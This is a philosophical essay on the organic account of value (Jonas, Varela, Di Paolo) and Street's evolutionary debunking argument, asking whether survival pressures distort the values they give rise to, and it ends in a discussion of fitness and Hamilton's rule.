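# Whether values grounded in an organism's survival are distorted by survival pressures

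## How the need to stay alive could give rise to value

Suppose a farmer owns the last working well in a drought. Water matters to her because she and her children would die without it. When the neighbours ask for some, the same need will probably incline her to put her own family's thirst ahead of theirs. Someone who never had to drink would not have this bias and might divide the water more fairly, but might also fail to see why it was worth dividing.

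Philosophers have mostly worked on these two possibilities separately. Hans Jonas (1903–1993) held that value came into the world with living beings, because a living being must act to stay alive. Several philosophers of biology and cognitive scientists have since developed his view, the organic account of value. Moral philosophers, meanwhile, have asked how natural selection affects the standing of our moral beliefs. The best-known treatment is Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which argues that evolution has strongly influenced what human beings value, and that realists about value cannot explain how this influence relates to the truths they believe in. Together, the two bodies of work raise the question of whether the need to survive distorts the values it gave rise to.

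Realists about value think that some evaluative truths hold independently of all evaluative attitudes, which include any state of valuing, from a felt pull towards something to a considered moral judgement. For a realist, torturing someone for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Antirealists think that evaluative truth depends in some way on the attitudes of valuing beings. It is not obvious which side the organic account falls on. It makes value depend on the existence of living beings, which sounds antirealist, but seawater would not become good for a thirsty person just because she approved of it.

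### Metabolism and precariousness

Jonas began with metabolism, the constant exchange of matter between an organism and its surroundings. A stone stays the same stone as long as the same matter holds together, but an organism has to replace its matter to remain what it is. A mouse takes in food, air and water, builds part of them into its tissues and gets rid of the rest, so its molecules change while it remains the same mouse. Jonas concluded that an organism lasts as a form of activity rather than as a quantity of matter. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct him as arguing that a stone may be only the sum of its parts, whereas an organism has to keep achieving its own unity.

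An organism therefore has to stay active to exist. As Thompson (2004) puts it in *Life and mind*, stasis means death. A car in a garage is still a car, but a mouse whose metabolism stops is dead. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, the paper that brought Jonas into current debates about life and mind, quote his remark that organisms "only exist because of what they are doing". Philosophers in this tradition call this condition precariousness, meaning that a being would cease to exist if it stopped the activity that maintains it. Jonas's phrase was "needful freedom", because the organism does not depend on any particular batch of matter but always needs more.

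If a being exists only through its own activity, and that activity needs supplies from outside, then some events help the being continue and others threaten to end it. Food and poison therefore have a value for it that they don't have for a stone. Weber and Varela describe the organism as living under "concern" (*Sorge*), a word that Heidegger had used of human beings and that Jonas extended to every living thing. Hverven and Netland explain that in the existentialist tradition the word means a practical engagement that usually goes on without awareness, so it need not involve conscious worry.

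For Jonas, the question about survival was "duration of what?" rather than how long something lasts. Rocks outlast animals, and he wrote that if permanence were what counted, life should never have started. An organism maintains a particular way of living, so Weber and Varela refuse to describe its activity as survival for survival's sake. On the organic account, a mouse has to stay alive for anything to be good for it, but staying alive need not be the only thing that is good for it.

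### Self-production and the bacterium's sugar

Jonas had no scientific theory of how matter could organise itself in this way. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela supplied one in the early 1970s, under the name autopoiesis, or self-production. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes produces components that continuously regenerate the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit. The standard example is a single cell. Its metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals close enough together to keep reacting.

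Hverven and Netland point out that Maturana and Varela at first kept purposes out of the theory. Varela later changed his mind, and his paper with Weber, published after his death in 2001, presents autopoiesis as the empirical support that Jonas had lacked. Kant had described an organism as both cause and effect of itself. He thought that human beings cannot help judging such things in terms of purposes, but he did not claim to know that the purposes are really there. Weber and Varela disagree with him and claim that they are. They argue that an artefact such as a car has a purpose only because somebody made it for one, while an organism has the purpose of keeping itself in existence, independently of any observer. Enactivism, the school of thought about the mind that grew out of Varela's work, adopts much of this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among enactivism's cornerstones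 the idea that minds arise through precarious, self-sustaining activity.

Varela's favourite illustration is a bacterium in sugar water, and Thompson gives the plainest account of it. Some bacteria tumble about at random until they face a direction in which the sugar gets more concentrated, then swim forward. Receptors in the cell membrane respond to the sugar, and flagella turn together to propel the cell. The sugar, sucrose in this case, exists whether or not any bacterium does, but nothing in its molecular structure makes it a nutrient. It becomes one only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. Varela described the organism's world as having a surplus of significance over the merely physical environment.

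Thompson uses the term "sense-making" for the activity that produces this surplus. An organism makes sense of its surroundings by treating the things in them according to how they affect its own survival. In his account, life in its minimal form is autopoiesis, which produces an individual with a domain of things it can interact with. The organism's activity makes some things in that domain attractive and others repellent. Thompson then equates sense-making with a minimal kind of cognition. The philosopher Margaret Boden objects that this confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson answers that every living thing counts as adapted as long as it has not fallen apart, and that sense-making is what an organism does to stay adapted. This dispute matters little for the question of value, because sugar could be good for the bacterium even if the bacterium knew nothing.

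It matters more whether the bacterium experiences anything as it swims. Jonas asked where inwardness could begin if not at the beginning of life. Thompson is more cautious, and holds that sense-making shows the organism's autonomy but not necessarily consciousness. A bacterium is also very different from a farmer. Weber and Varela concede that a multicellular animal does not produce itself in quite the way a cell does. They suggest that it inherits the capacity for sense-making through the organisation of its nervous system, and refer to other work for the details. So the bacterium is a model for human values, and the evidence for extending the account to humans is mostly that humans and bacteria share an ancestry and a metabolism.

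### The "mother-value"

Weber and Varela trace everything else that anyone values to the organism's striving to stay alive. They call the "Yes!" to our own continued existence "the mother-value of all values". Jonas used "Yes!" as a metaphor for how an organism, by acting to stay alive, treats its own existence as worth having. Since only a being that can die has to do this, Jonas suggested that mortality was "the narrow door" through which value entered an indifferent universe.

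Weber (2002), in *Feeling the signs*, translates more of the Jonas passage than is summarized here, and there the "mother value" is the ability to feel, not the wish to continue. Jonas wrote that the mere presence of feeling is infinitely superior to its total absence, and that something can be worth the effort only for a being that feels. Weber reconciles the two versions by treating feeling as the way an organism experiences its interest in itself. But the two versions can favor different choices, as when a patient could live another ten years in severe pain or one year in comfort. The ten years have an initial advantage if every value descends from the wish to continue, but not if every value descends from feeling. In the second case, the struggle to survive explains only how feeling came to exist. The charge that survival distorts our values is much easier to make against Weber and Varela's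 version, because it makes survival part of the content of value and not just its history.

### Why self-production needs adaptivity

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that Weber and Varela had drawn their conclusion too quickly. A system either produces itself or it does not. If that is the only standard, nothing can be better or worse for a cell while it is alive, and only death is bad for it. A bacterium in thin sugar water still produces itself, as does one in rich sugar water, so the standard gives the first no reason to swim toward more sugar.

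By comparison, a person walking towards a cliff is on the ground until he goes over the edge, and then he is falling. If he could detect only whether he was on the ground or falling, ten metres from the edge would seem the same to him as one metre. To turn back in time, he has to notice that he is getting closer to the edge and treat that as something to avoid.

Di Paolo therefore adds a further requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive organism can regulate its own states and its relations with its surroundings with respect to the limits of its viability, the range of conditions in which it can stay alive. It detects when it is heading towards a limit and acts before reaching it. With adaptivity, events can be better or worse for an organism by degrees, and risk, fatigue and illness can be bad for it even if it survives them. Hverven and Netland regard this as a significant development, and they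 mention a case that shows why precariousness alone is not enough. A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter and energy flow through it, and it goes out if the process stops. But there is no evidence so far that a flame can adjust how it interacts with its surroundings, and few people think that wax is good for flames in the way that sugar is good for bacteria.

Adaptivity also allows for mistakes, because the tendencies an organism responds to are only a rough guide to its viability. An animal that likes sweet things, for example, will drink a sweetener that does not feed it. So the organic account already contains one kind of distorted value, liking something that does the organism no good. But the standard of correctness here is the organism's own survival, whereas a moral philosopher who calls the farmer's values distorted does not mean that she has misjudged how much water she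 needs.

### Do organisms have purposes, or do we read them in?

Many critics think the account depends on projection. We know what it is like to want something, so when we see a bacterium swim towards sugar, we credit it with a want. In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science Reappraising Enactivism's Jonasian Turn*, Villalobos and Ward (2016) argue against Varela's followers that this inference from human experience to all organisms is anthropomorphic and conflicts with science as we know it. They say enactivists should either drop the inference or explain what other conception of science could allow it. They propose an alternative based on Maturana, which they say keeps enactivism's useful tools without the anthropomorphism. In related work with Ekaterina Abramova, Villalobos describes living things as machines made of deterministic processes. On this view, any directedness is attributed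 by an observer, and genuine aims appear only with human language.

Hverven and Netland collect Jonas's answers to this kind of criticism. He argued that modern science does not look for purposes because of a rule about method, not because it has found that nature has none. Anyone who argues that there are no purposes is trying to convince somebody, and so has a purpose. And if human beings have purposes and share their descent with all other organisms, it would be odd if they were the only organisms that had them.

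These answers are not equally strong. The point about method is good, but it shows only that the question is open. The point about self-contradiction applies to beings who argue, so it does not cover bacteria. The appeal to common descent is weaker than it looks, since eyes and language also appeared gradually in a single tree of life, and nobody infers that bacteria have rudimentary forms of either. The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras still objects that nothing about metabolism as an external process justifies adding an inner life to it. On Hverven and Netland's reading, Jonas would have agreed. He did not think anyone could deduce purposes from chemistry, but thought we recognise other living bodies as living because we are alive ourselves. Hverven and Netland admit that a problem remains, because Jonas seems to grant purposes to organisms in proportion to their resemblance to us.

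Other defenders turn to biology instead. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, a commentary on Villalobos and Ward, replies that enactivism does try to give a rigorous scientific justification for its claims about purpose. Di Paolo's work supports this reply, because one can define viability and adaptivity without mentioning what it is like to be human. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, another commentary, argues that the charge of "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and could also be made against the critics' own position.

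The biological definitions probably do support a modest claim, that there are conditions under which an organism does well or badly, whatever an observer thinks of it. They do not show that doing badly matters to the organism. Nobody doubts that the farmer minds about the water, but it remains doubtful that she minds *because* she is a precarious being. Every human being is precarious and values things, so we cannot tell from humans alone whether valuing depends on precariousness. The bacterium was supposed to be much better evidence, because it does little besides maintain itself. If the critics are right that nothing matters to a bacterium, the organic account loses its best support, and it becomes easier to suppose that a being could care about things without having its existence at stake.

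### The argument that survival distorts value

Combined with the evolutionary claim from ethics, the organic account yields the following argument.

1. Value originates in the activity by which precarious living beings keep themselves in existence.
2. Survival pressures shaped the content of human values: what people want, fear, love and condemn.
3. Those pressures favoured values that were useful to have, and did not track moral truth.
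4. Human values are therefore distorted.
5. A non-precarious judge, whose own existence does not depend on what it does and is not under threat, escapes the distortion.

The argument implies that, in the drought, someone who needs no water should decide about the well instead of the farmer and her neighbours.

One can also accept premise 1 and draw the opposite conclusion about the judge. If value originates in precarious self-maintenance, a judge with nothing to maintain would be blind to value rather than impartial. Weber and Varela write that a world without organisms would be a world without meaning. Jonas similarly concluded that "life can be known only by life." He imagined a god who is a pure mathematician, who made the world as extended matter and knows it only as that. Jonas thought this god could follow every particle in the farmer's body and still miss that the particles make up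 an individual with a centre of its own.

Jonas's thought experiment is not enough to establish the rival conclusion. His god fails to notice that there are living beings at all. The thought experiment does not show whether a judge who had learned from the farmer and her neighbours that they were alive and suffering would weigh their claims badly. It also does not separate being alive from being under threat, which are not quite the same.

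Premise 1 creates a problem for the conclusion about the unbiased judge. On a strict reading, only precarious beings can value anything, so the non-precarious judge has no values and cannot correct anybody else's. On a looser reading, premise 1 is about how valuing began on earth, and a later being might acquire values in some other way, for example by learning them from people. This leaves room for the unbiased judge, but the origin of value then contributes little to the charge of distortion, which depends on premises 2 and 3 however value began.

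Nobody seems to have stated this whole argument, though a version may exist in print. Jonas and Varela supply premise 1. Street is the obvious source for premises 2 and 3, although natural selection works on reproductive success, not individual survival. Weber and Varela published their paper four years before hers and were writing about Kant, not moral truth. Street concludes that realism about value is in trouble, not that our values are distorted, and she thinks antirealists can easily accept the evolutionary history. Jonas went on to derive moral duties from the value he found in organisms, so he had no reason to regard that value as a source of error. It would be unfair to attribute the argument's conclusion to any of them.

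## Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's argument is a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief loses its justification because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form. A causal premise states why someone holds the belief. An epistemic premise adds that this cause is "off track", meaning that it does not tend to lead people to the truth. The conclusion is that the person is not justified in holding the belief.

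Suppose the farmer tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that her well will last until autumn. The coin has no connection with the groundwater, so although the belief might still be true, she has no reason to keep it once she remembers where she got it. Kahane, who also uses a coin-toss example, stresses that a debunking argument can only remove the support for a belief, without supporting the opposite belief.

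Often the origin of a belief has no bearing on whether we should accept it. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, refuting Marx would require finding fault with his reasons. The disease might only have drawn his attention to something true, or he might have found good reasons for the view later. A debunker therefore has to show that the belief has a cause that doesn't track the truth, and that this cause excludes any influence that does. Kahane thinks that origins matter most where people have run out of reasons, which happens often in ethics. Someone who believes that pain is bad can seldom say more than that it seems so. If a cause that doesn't track the truth explains why it seems so, the belief has no other support.

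### Three targets

Some debunking arguments target a single judgement. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push one person onto the track to stop it. Joshua Greene suggests that natural selection gave humans a strong aversion to killing at close range, and that killing by machinery is too recent to trigger it. Peter Singer adds that whether a way of killing was available a million years ago cannot make a moral difference. Both conclude that we should not trust the reluctance to push.

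Richard Joyce argues that nobody has grounds for holding any moral belief, because the best explanation of how humans acquired a moral sense doesn't require any moral belief to be true. He would still keep moral talk as a useful fiction.

Street argues against realism, a theory about what value is. Kahane points out that she and Joyce start from nearly the same premises and both think realism and evolution together lead to scepticism. Joyce accepts the scepticism because he believes that moral language makes claims about norms that hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. Street finds it so implausible that she counts it against realism. She therefore presents the claim that evolution has distorted our values as an unacceptable consequence of realism.

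### The influence of selection on values

Street's first premise is that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on the content of human evaluative judgements. She supports it with a list of judgements that people in many cultures make and a second list that reverses them.

| | Common judgement | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If something would help you survive, that is a reason for it | That is a reason against it |
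| 2 | If something would benefit a relative, that is a reason to do it | That is a reason not to do it |
| 3 | We owe more to our own children than to complete strangers | We owe more to complete strangers |
| 4 | If someone has treated you well, that is a reason to treat them well | That is a reason to harm them |
| 5 | Altruists deserve admiration and reward | Altruists deserve dislike and punishment |
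| 6 | If someone has deliberately harmed you, that is a reason to shun or punish them | That is a reason to seek them out and reward them |

A creature that accepted the first reversal would run off cliffs and seek out predators, and would leave few descendants. Street explains the second and third judgements by kin selection, the theory that genes can spread by making their carriers help relatives who share them. She explains the last three by reciprocal altruism, the theory that helping others can benefit the helper if they return the help. If most people accepted the reversals, she says, that would be powerful evidence against her premise. She also points to chimpanzees, which seem to treat another chimpanzee's help as counting in favour of helping it in return.

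The lists are weaker evidence than they look, because cultural history could also have eliminated the reversed values. A society whose members punished altruists and harmed their benefactors would probably fall apart even if genes had no effect on anyone's values. The chimpanzees are stronger evidence, because they did not learn to favour their helpers from human moral teaching. Street concedes that claims about what chimpanzees experience still need careful testing.

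Street argues that selection shaped our moral judgements indirectly, through basic evaluative tendencies. These are unreflective pulls towards something, such as a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks. They are much older than language, and selection shaped them directly. They in turn influenced our full evaluative judgements, which need language and which a person can step back from and question. Street does not claim that our ancestors first made such judgements and selection then picked among them. Selection can act only on heritable differences, and whether a person accepts the sentence "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends more on upbringing than on genes.

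People can notice an evolved tendency in themselves and decide to resist it, so these tendencies influence their judgements without controlling them. Street's argument requires only that if the tendencies had been very different, the judgements would have been different too, in loosely corresponding ways. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers mate with them soon afterwards. If humans had evolved like lions, men might have felt that such killings were called for, and women might not have held the killings against them. Human moral codes would presumably have reflected these attitudes.

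Realists have to say how selection's influence on our values relates to the evaluative truths they believe in. They can deny or assert a relation, and Street argues that neither option is tenable.

### If selection had nothing to do with the truth

Street compares a realist who denies any relation between selection and evaluative truth to a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The sailor could get there only by luck. Selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever judgements helped them to reproduce, and on this view there is no reason to expect those judgements to be true. There are so many possible evaluative judgements that a large overlap between the useful ones and the true ones would be a remarkable coincidence. The realist has to conclude that most of our values are probably wrong.

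An obvious objection is that people do not simply act on their evolved tendencies. They have reflected on them for thousands of years and have given up many. Street agrees that reflection has had a large effect but denies that it could have brought anyone closer to the evaluative truths that realists believe in. To assess one evaluative judgement, a person has to rely on others. If a farmer wonders whether it is fair to put her own family first, she might consult her belief that thirst matters equally whoever is thirsty, or her belief that parents have special duties. Those beliefs have causes too. The usual method in ethics is to look for reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches after revising her judgements until they fit one another and the facts. Street argues that if a person's starting judgements are mostly mistaken, so are the judgements she uses to revise them. Street compares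 this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (McKay 2023) defends the same conclusion against realists who think that reflection gives us independent access to moral truth.

Street argues that reflection cannot correct our values because it tests evaluative judgements against other evaluative judgements. This follows only if the judgements we start with are mostly wrong. A navigator with ten charts, nine of them accurate, can find the bad one by comparing them, but if nine are bad, comparison will not tell her which to trust. Street relies on this difference when she considers science. Scientists also test their judgements against other judgements, but the ones they start with need not be mostly false, because it was useful for our ancestors to be right about fires, predators and cliffs. So a realist who admits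 that selection had nothing to do with evaluative truth cannot appeal to reflection to correct our values, but someone who thinks that selection got a good part of them right, for whatever reason, still can.

### If selection favoured true values

Street thinks it more plausible for the realist to assert a connection between evolutionary pressures and evaluative truths. The natural proposal is the tracking account, which holds that evolution favoured certain value judgements because they were true. Derek Parfit suggested to her that, just as cheetahs were selected for speed and giraffes for long necks, humans may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons. Creatures that could see what they had reason to do would have survived better than those that could not.

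The tracking account is a hypothesis about the causes of human psychology, so Street says it has to compete with other such hypotheses. Her alternative is the adaptive link account, on which evolution favoured certain value judgements because they prompted useful behaviour, whether or not they were true. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap closes on an insect. Each mechanism links a circumstance to a response that helps the organism survive and reproduce. In Street's view, a value judgement does the same by making a response *seem called for*. The farmer believes that her children's thirst is a reason to fetch water. On the tracking account, she inherited a tendency to believe this because her ancestors grasped a truth about what parents ought to do. On the adaptive link account, she inherited it because parents with this tendency fetched more water and had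 more surviving children.

On the adaptive link account, our ancestors still needed true beliefs. They had to know whose child was thirsty and where the water was, and to return favours they had to remember who had done them. Street distinguishes the capacity to detect circumstances from the capacity to pair a circumstance with a response. She thinks selection made the first accurate, but the second only had to be useful.

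Street prefers the adaptive link account for three reasons, the first of which is parsimony. The account explains why we have the values we do without appealing to independent evaluative truths, which the tracking account needs. Realists can reply that they already believe in such truths on other grounds. But on the tracking account, these truths also played a causal role in human evolution, and most realists had no other grounds for believing that.

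Her second reason is that the tracking account is obscure. Knowing the truth about a fire is useful because fires burn people, but most organisms would gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, and an organ for doing so would waste energy. So the realist has to explain why detecting evaluative truths would have been useful. Many realists hold that we cannot reduce these truths to natural facts and that they have no physical effects, which would mean they cannot harm a creature the way a fire can. Realists who identify evaluative facts with natural facts can say more about why detecting them would have been useful, although Street argues that the dilemma returns for them.

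The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account. Few people judge that infanticide is admirable, or that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. On the adaptive link account, this is because such judgements would have been useless or harmful to anyone who made them. The tracking account's only explanation is that they are false, which is not enough, since people believe plenty of false things. Street also argues that the tracking account cannot explain evolved tendencies that many of us now reject, such as the inclination to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group. It also doesn't explain why the supposed truths so often coincide with what would have been useful to believe anyway.

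The point about explanation seems the strongest of the three, because it concerns facts that both sides accept and have to account for. However, Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail, so moral realists can resist the dilemma. Even if he is right, a realist would still need positive evidence that the tracking account is the better explanation.

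Street claims that any realist who asserts a connection between evolved values and true values must accept the tracking account. Later critics have disputed this with third-factor replies, in which they argue that something else, such as the goodness of survival, explains why the two agree.

### How speculative is the evolutionary premise?

Street makes a conditional argument that if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she supposes, realism about value faces a serious problem. She relies on evolutionary psychology, which explains mental traits by natural selection, and calls the field difficult and relatively new. She also warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation, since some spread by genetic drift, or random changes in gene frequency. She is sceptical about the details of her own account but confident enough of its outlines to explore what would follow.

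Disputing the details of the evolutionary story does not help the realist much. Kahane argues that it does not matter which evolutionary story is true, as long as some such story is. If a value spread by drift and not because it was useful, its origin is even more a matter of chance. He compares a critic who raises this point to someone who defends free will by showing that our choices are completely random. *Evolutionary debunking arguments and the explanatory scope of natural selection* rejects a different objection, that debunkers misunderstand what kinds of fact natural selection can explain. Street had already acknowledged that selection can explain why a tendency is widespread in a population, but not why a particular person holds a particular view.

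It is more doubtful that selection influenced our values as extensively as Street says. She calls them "thoroughly saturated" with its influence, and Kahane asks whether that means all of them, most or just many. Values vary greatly between cultures and over time, and disagreements about the facts do not explain all of this variation, so it is very unlikely that every value has a straightforward evolutionary explanation. Street can answer that she never claimed this, since in her account culture and reflection changed the evaluative tendencies that selection supplied. But then she needs the argument about contaminated tools to show that these later influences did not bring our values closer to the truth.

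Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, gives chance a larger part in the argument. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 per cent of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated, while coalitions of females lead the much more peaceful bonobos. The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks the two species diverged because there were no gorillas south of the Congo River, where the bonobos live, so the bonobos did not have to compete with them for food. Koon reasons that if the absence of gorillas could make that much difference, small changes in our own past could have given us very different moral instincts. He compares moral evolution to a roulette wheel on which each pocket holds a different set of moral beliefs. If the sets largely contradict one another, most of them must contain many false beliefs. So a person who got her beliefs from a spin of the wheel should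 distrust them, even if she does not know which beliefs are true.

Koon uses the roulette comparison to reply to Katia Vavova, who argues that we cannot tell whether our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken unless we may assume something about what morality is like. Similarly, we cannot know that the sailor has missed Bermuda without some idea of where Bermuda is. The roulette comparison avoids this problem, but only if the sets of beliefs really do conflict. Some might not, because a rule that suits creatures that live like bees need not contradict a rule that suits humans if both follow from a more general truth about what is good for living things.

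Koon makes an exception for a few instincts, mainly the tendency to see one's own pain as bad and mothers' affection for their children. Selection would have favoured these in almost any conditions our ancestors might have faced. This matters for the organic account because chance gives the least reason to doubt the values closest to an organism's striving to stay alive. Street's main charge still applies to them, because selection would have favoured them whether or not they were true.

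### Moral insight as a by-product

Our skill at astrophysics is a by-product of more general abilities that natural selection favoured in our ancestors. A realist might say the same about moral insight. Perhaps our ancestors evolved the power to reason because it helped them find food and outwit rivals, and people later found they could also use it to see what is right.

If our capacity to grasp evaluative truth is a by-product of some other ability, Street asks how the evolution of that other ability was related to evaluative truth. If there was no relation, it would be a remarkable fluke that the ability also let us grasp evaluative truths. She thinks grasping independent evaluative truths would take a complex and specialised capacity, like the human eye, which nobody believes arose in its present form as an accidental by-product of selection for something else. If there was a relation,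 the other ability must already have included some basic grasp of evaluative truth. The realist then has to explain where that grasp came from, which leads back to the tracking account.

The comparison with the eye assumes that moral insight needs a special faculty. A realist who thinks that moral insight is just general reasoning applied to moral questions will reject this assumption. General reasoning produced astrophysics, but astrophysicists also had observations to reason from, and the realist needs something comparable in ethics. If reasoning can establish some evaluative premises by itself, the by-product reply succeeds. If it can only draw out the consequences of values people already have, it starts from values that selection supplied, and Street's argument about contaminated tools applies. Evidence about how moral reasoning evolved is unlikely to settle this disagreement about how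 it works.

### Does the argument undermine itself?

Debunkers rely on principles about when a belief is justified. Koon's version of the argument starts from the claim that our moral instincts were selected mainly for something other than producing true moral beliefs. If realism is true, this is evidence that our moral beliefs are unreliable, unless we can check them with some other faculty, and the argument holds that we have none. It concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified, on the principle that good evidence of a belief's unreliability defeats its justification. Vavova, Selim Berker, and Arnon Levy and Yair Levy have raised versions of the same objection. They argue that our sense of what justifies a belief also evolved, so if evolution discredits our views about right and wrong, it should also discredit our views about good evidence, including the debunker's principle.

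Koon's simplest answer is that nobody has shown that the two cases are alike. Researchers largely agree that moral instincts evolved to help people cooperate, but almost nobody has studied how our standards of evidence arose. He gives this answer little weight because future research could remove the difference. Those standards may have evolved because they helped our ancestors form true beliefs about their surroundings, or because they helped members of a group agree. Either way, they would not have evolved to reveal independent truths about justification.

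Koon's next answer to the self-undermining objection uses an imaginary drug. Eric has just formed opinions on several difficult moral questions when he learns that he has taken Stopsucarin, which impairs reasoning about all normative matters, including what counts as good evidence. He decides to suspend judgement on those questions, which seems sensible. According to the objection, he should keep his new opinions, because he used the same impaired reasoning to decide to give them up. Koon finds this absurd, because Eric has even more cause for doubt if his reasoning about evidence is also unreliable.

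This seems to show that realists cannot restore confidence in their moral beliefs by pointing out that their standards of evidence are in doubt too. But the right response for Eric is to suspend judgement about everything normative, and Koon admits that Eric could not even be confident that this was the right response. Someone in Eric's position would not be justified in drawing Street's more definite conclusion that realism is false.

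Koon's remaining answer matters most for Street. It is that the objection applies only to realists about reasons for belief, and most debunkers are not realists about them. Street suspects that her dilemma applies to such reasons too, and Koon notes that she is a constructivist about them, meaning she thinks they depend in some way on our own judgements. If they do, it is no mystery how we could know them. Street also considers whether antirealists rely on suspect values when they argue for antirealism. She replies that an alien investigator with entirely different values could reach the same conclusion from the same considerations. However, she assumes that the alien would agree with us about what counts as a reason for belief, and admits that this complicates the reply.

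So Street can avoid contradicting herself by extending her antirealism to evidence. But *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, records a common response that antirealism about reasons for belief is "crazy talk". Fingerprints on a knife seem to be a reason to believe that somebody held it, whatever anyone's attitudes are. A realist who is sure of this can reject Street's argument because it leads to a view of evidence that he finds incredible, just as she rejects realism because it leads to a scepticism that she finds incredible. Koon himself thinks that moral realism and realism about reasons for belief are probably either both true or both false. He expects that both are false, but says that he has not argued for this.

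*Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, an article in *Ratio*, makes a broader version of this complaint. It argues that debunkers can overcome the problems facing them only by assuming, or first establishing, the conclusion they want. This seems too strong as a criticism of Street, who does not begin by assuming that realism is false, though she does need a good deal of philosophy besides the evolutionary history.

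### Whether every judgement is affected

Evolution may undermine some value judgements and leave others alone. Kahane thinks that if we can tell roughly how much evolution has influenced each belief, we should take a Bayesian approach and lower our confidence in each belief in proportion. In the drought, we should probably lower our confidence most in the farmer's conviction that her own children come first. It is the third judgement on Street's list, and kin selection explains it very well. We might lower our confidence less in her belief that she should not lie to the neighbours about how much water is left.

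Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, argue that debunkers should keep to narrow targets of this kind. They think that when a debunker blames a general factor, such as evolution or emotion, for a large class of moral beliefs, either the factor is not a main basis for those beliefs or it does not make them unjustified. The first possibility is a real problem for Street, because selection influences most considered judgements only indirectly. She would say that many indirect influences, all pushing in directions unrelated to the truth, are enough for her argument.

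Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, applies to ethics the distinction scientists commonly make between folk and theoretical judgements. It is a folk judgement that a moving cart stops unless something keeps pushing it, and a theoretical judgement that it would roll on forever without friction. Scarfone concludes that the debunking argument threatens only theories whose theoretical judgements are inferred merely from folk judgements. The argument would then be much less powerful than its supporters suppose, although it would still rule out what may be a common way of defending moral claims.

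Scarfone's argument has a narrower target than Street's, but how many moral theories escape it depends on whether any can be supported by something other than judgments about particular cases. A physicist can check a theory of motion by measuring carts, but a moral philosopher usually checks a theory of fairness by asking what seems fair in particular cases. If that is the only check available, Scarfone's argument applies to nearly every moral theory, and its conclusion is close to Street's.

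Kahane also doubts that a limited version would leave ordinary morality much as it is. If evolution undermines only some of our values, he expects "some" to mean "very many", including our most basic beliefs about pleasure, pain, health and death. Existing moral theories would not be safe either, since philosophers developed all of them by reflecting on beliefs that included these. He doubts that whatever survived would resemble any current moral theory.

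## Survival and reproductive success

Street measures our values against moral truth, but realists and antirealists disagree about whether any such truth exists. Both sides can use a simpler standard, which is whether a value helps the organism that holds it stay alive. Selection can also pull an organism's values away from this standard. The phrase "survival pressures" tends to obscure this because people use it for both an individual's effort to stay alive and the competition to leave descendants.

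The organic account concerns the individual's effort. Weber and Varela distinguish the apparent design of living things, which Darwin explained by natural selection, from the purposes internal to a living individual, which interested Kant. They find value in the internal purposes. Natural selection depends on fitness, which is distinct from these purposes.

### Viability and fitness

On the organic account, with Di Paolo's addition, an event is bad for an organism to the extent that it pushes it towards the limits of its viability. How bad the event is for the organism depends only on that organism's own state.

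Fitness is expected reproductive success. For an animal that breeds once a year, in a population of steady size, biologists can write it as a sum:

W = l₁m₁ + l₂m₂ + l₃m₃ + …

Here l₁ is the chance that the animal is alive at age one, m₁ is the number of young it has at that age if it is alive, and later years follow the same pattern. Survival enters the sum only as a multiplier. If an animal will have no more young and does nothing for its relatives, its remaining years add nothing to its fitness, however healthy it is. A sterile mule, for example, can live for thirty years and have a fitness of zero.

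Survival and reproductive success usually go together. A dead animal cannot breed, so selection favours traits that keep the individual alive, such as thirst, fear of heights and dislike of rotten food. The two conflict when an organism can gain descendants, or save its relatives' descendants, by sacrificing its own life.

### Dying for relatives

In the 1960s the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. Hamilton's rule says that a tendency to help spreads when

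rB > C

C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and B is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a given gene from a shared ancestor. It is 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

Suppose a young woman drowns while saving three siblings from a flooded river, and each of the four would have two children if they survived. She loses two children, and her siblings have six that they would not otherwise have had. Weighted by the siblings' relatedness to her, which is 0.5, those six count as three, which is more than two. Counting lives instead of children gives the same answer, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1. If she saved only two siblings, the gain would equal the loss, and she would have to save nine first cousins for the gain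 to exceed it.

A tendency that leads an individual to die can become more common. Suppose a woman drowns while saving three siblings. A gene that inclined people to such rescues would be lost with her, but on average one and a half copies would survive in her siblings. She would not need to calculate this, and would presumably act out of love or panic. When the risk is smaller, fewer relatives need to be saved. If the rescue carried a one-in-four chance of drowning, saving one sibling would be enough, because the sibling's 0.5 chance of carrying the gene is greater than the rescuer's 0.25 chance of dying.

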